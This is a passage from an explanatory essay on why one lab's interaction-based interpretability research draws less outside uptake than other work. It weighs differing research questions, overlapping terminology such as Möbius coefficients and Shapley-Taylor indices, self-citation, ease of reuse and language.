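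Differences in research questions probably also matter. Ren and colleagues contrast their work with several well-known studies of networks' internal mechanisms. They want to know whether a network's logic is simple enough for people to understand at all, while researchers who trace circuits want to know which internal steps produce an answer. Someone trying to find a hidden goal inside a model has little immediate reason to read a proof about masked inputs. Butler and colleagues also separate the two kinds of work in their literature review, discussing the lab's sparsity proof in a paragraph on Fourier transforms and explainability, and mechanistic interpretability in another paragraph.

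There is also good evidence that terminology makes the work harder to follow. The California papers call the lab's AND interaction a Möbius coefficient. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan and others introduced in 2020, equals it for every set smaller than a chosen maximum size. A researcher can therefore calculate the same numbers without coming across Zhang's lab, and has no particular reason to cite it, since Harsanyi defined the quantity decades earlier. The lab also uses different terms in its own titles, including "sparse concepts", "symbolic concepts" and "interaction primitives", so a search for one could easily miss papers that use another.

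The lab's self-citation is easy to document, but its effect on outside researchers is unclear. It could make the program look closed, since a newcomer has to work through a chain of papers from one lab. It could also result from limited outside interest, because the lab has few other papers on the subject to cite.

One plausible reason GAIR's work is used more widely is that its open releases are easier for outsiders to use. Zhang's lab has also released code for several papers, but applying its method takes more work. Another group can add LIMO's examples to an existing training program and report the new test score. To use interactions, it has to choose the variables and baselines, run the model many times, and then interpret the resulting list of effects. This explanation fits how outsiders have used both labs' work, but it hasn't been tested directly.

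Language is a less convincing explanation, at least for the papers, because both labs write their main ones in English and the presenter in Seoul could work directly from them. Language might matter more for talks and informal discussion, where researchers often first hear about a method, but there is no good evidence either way.
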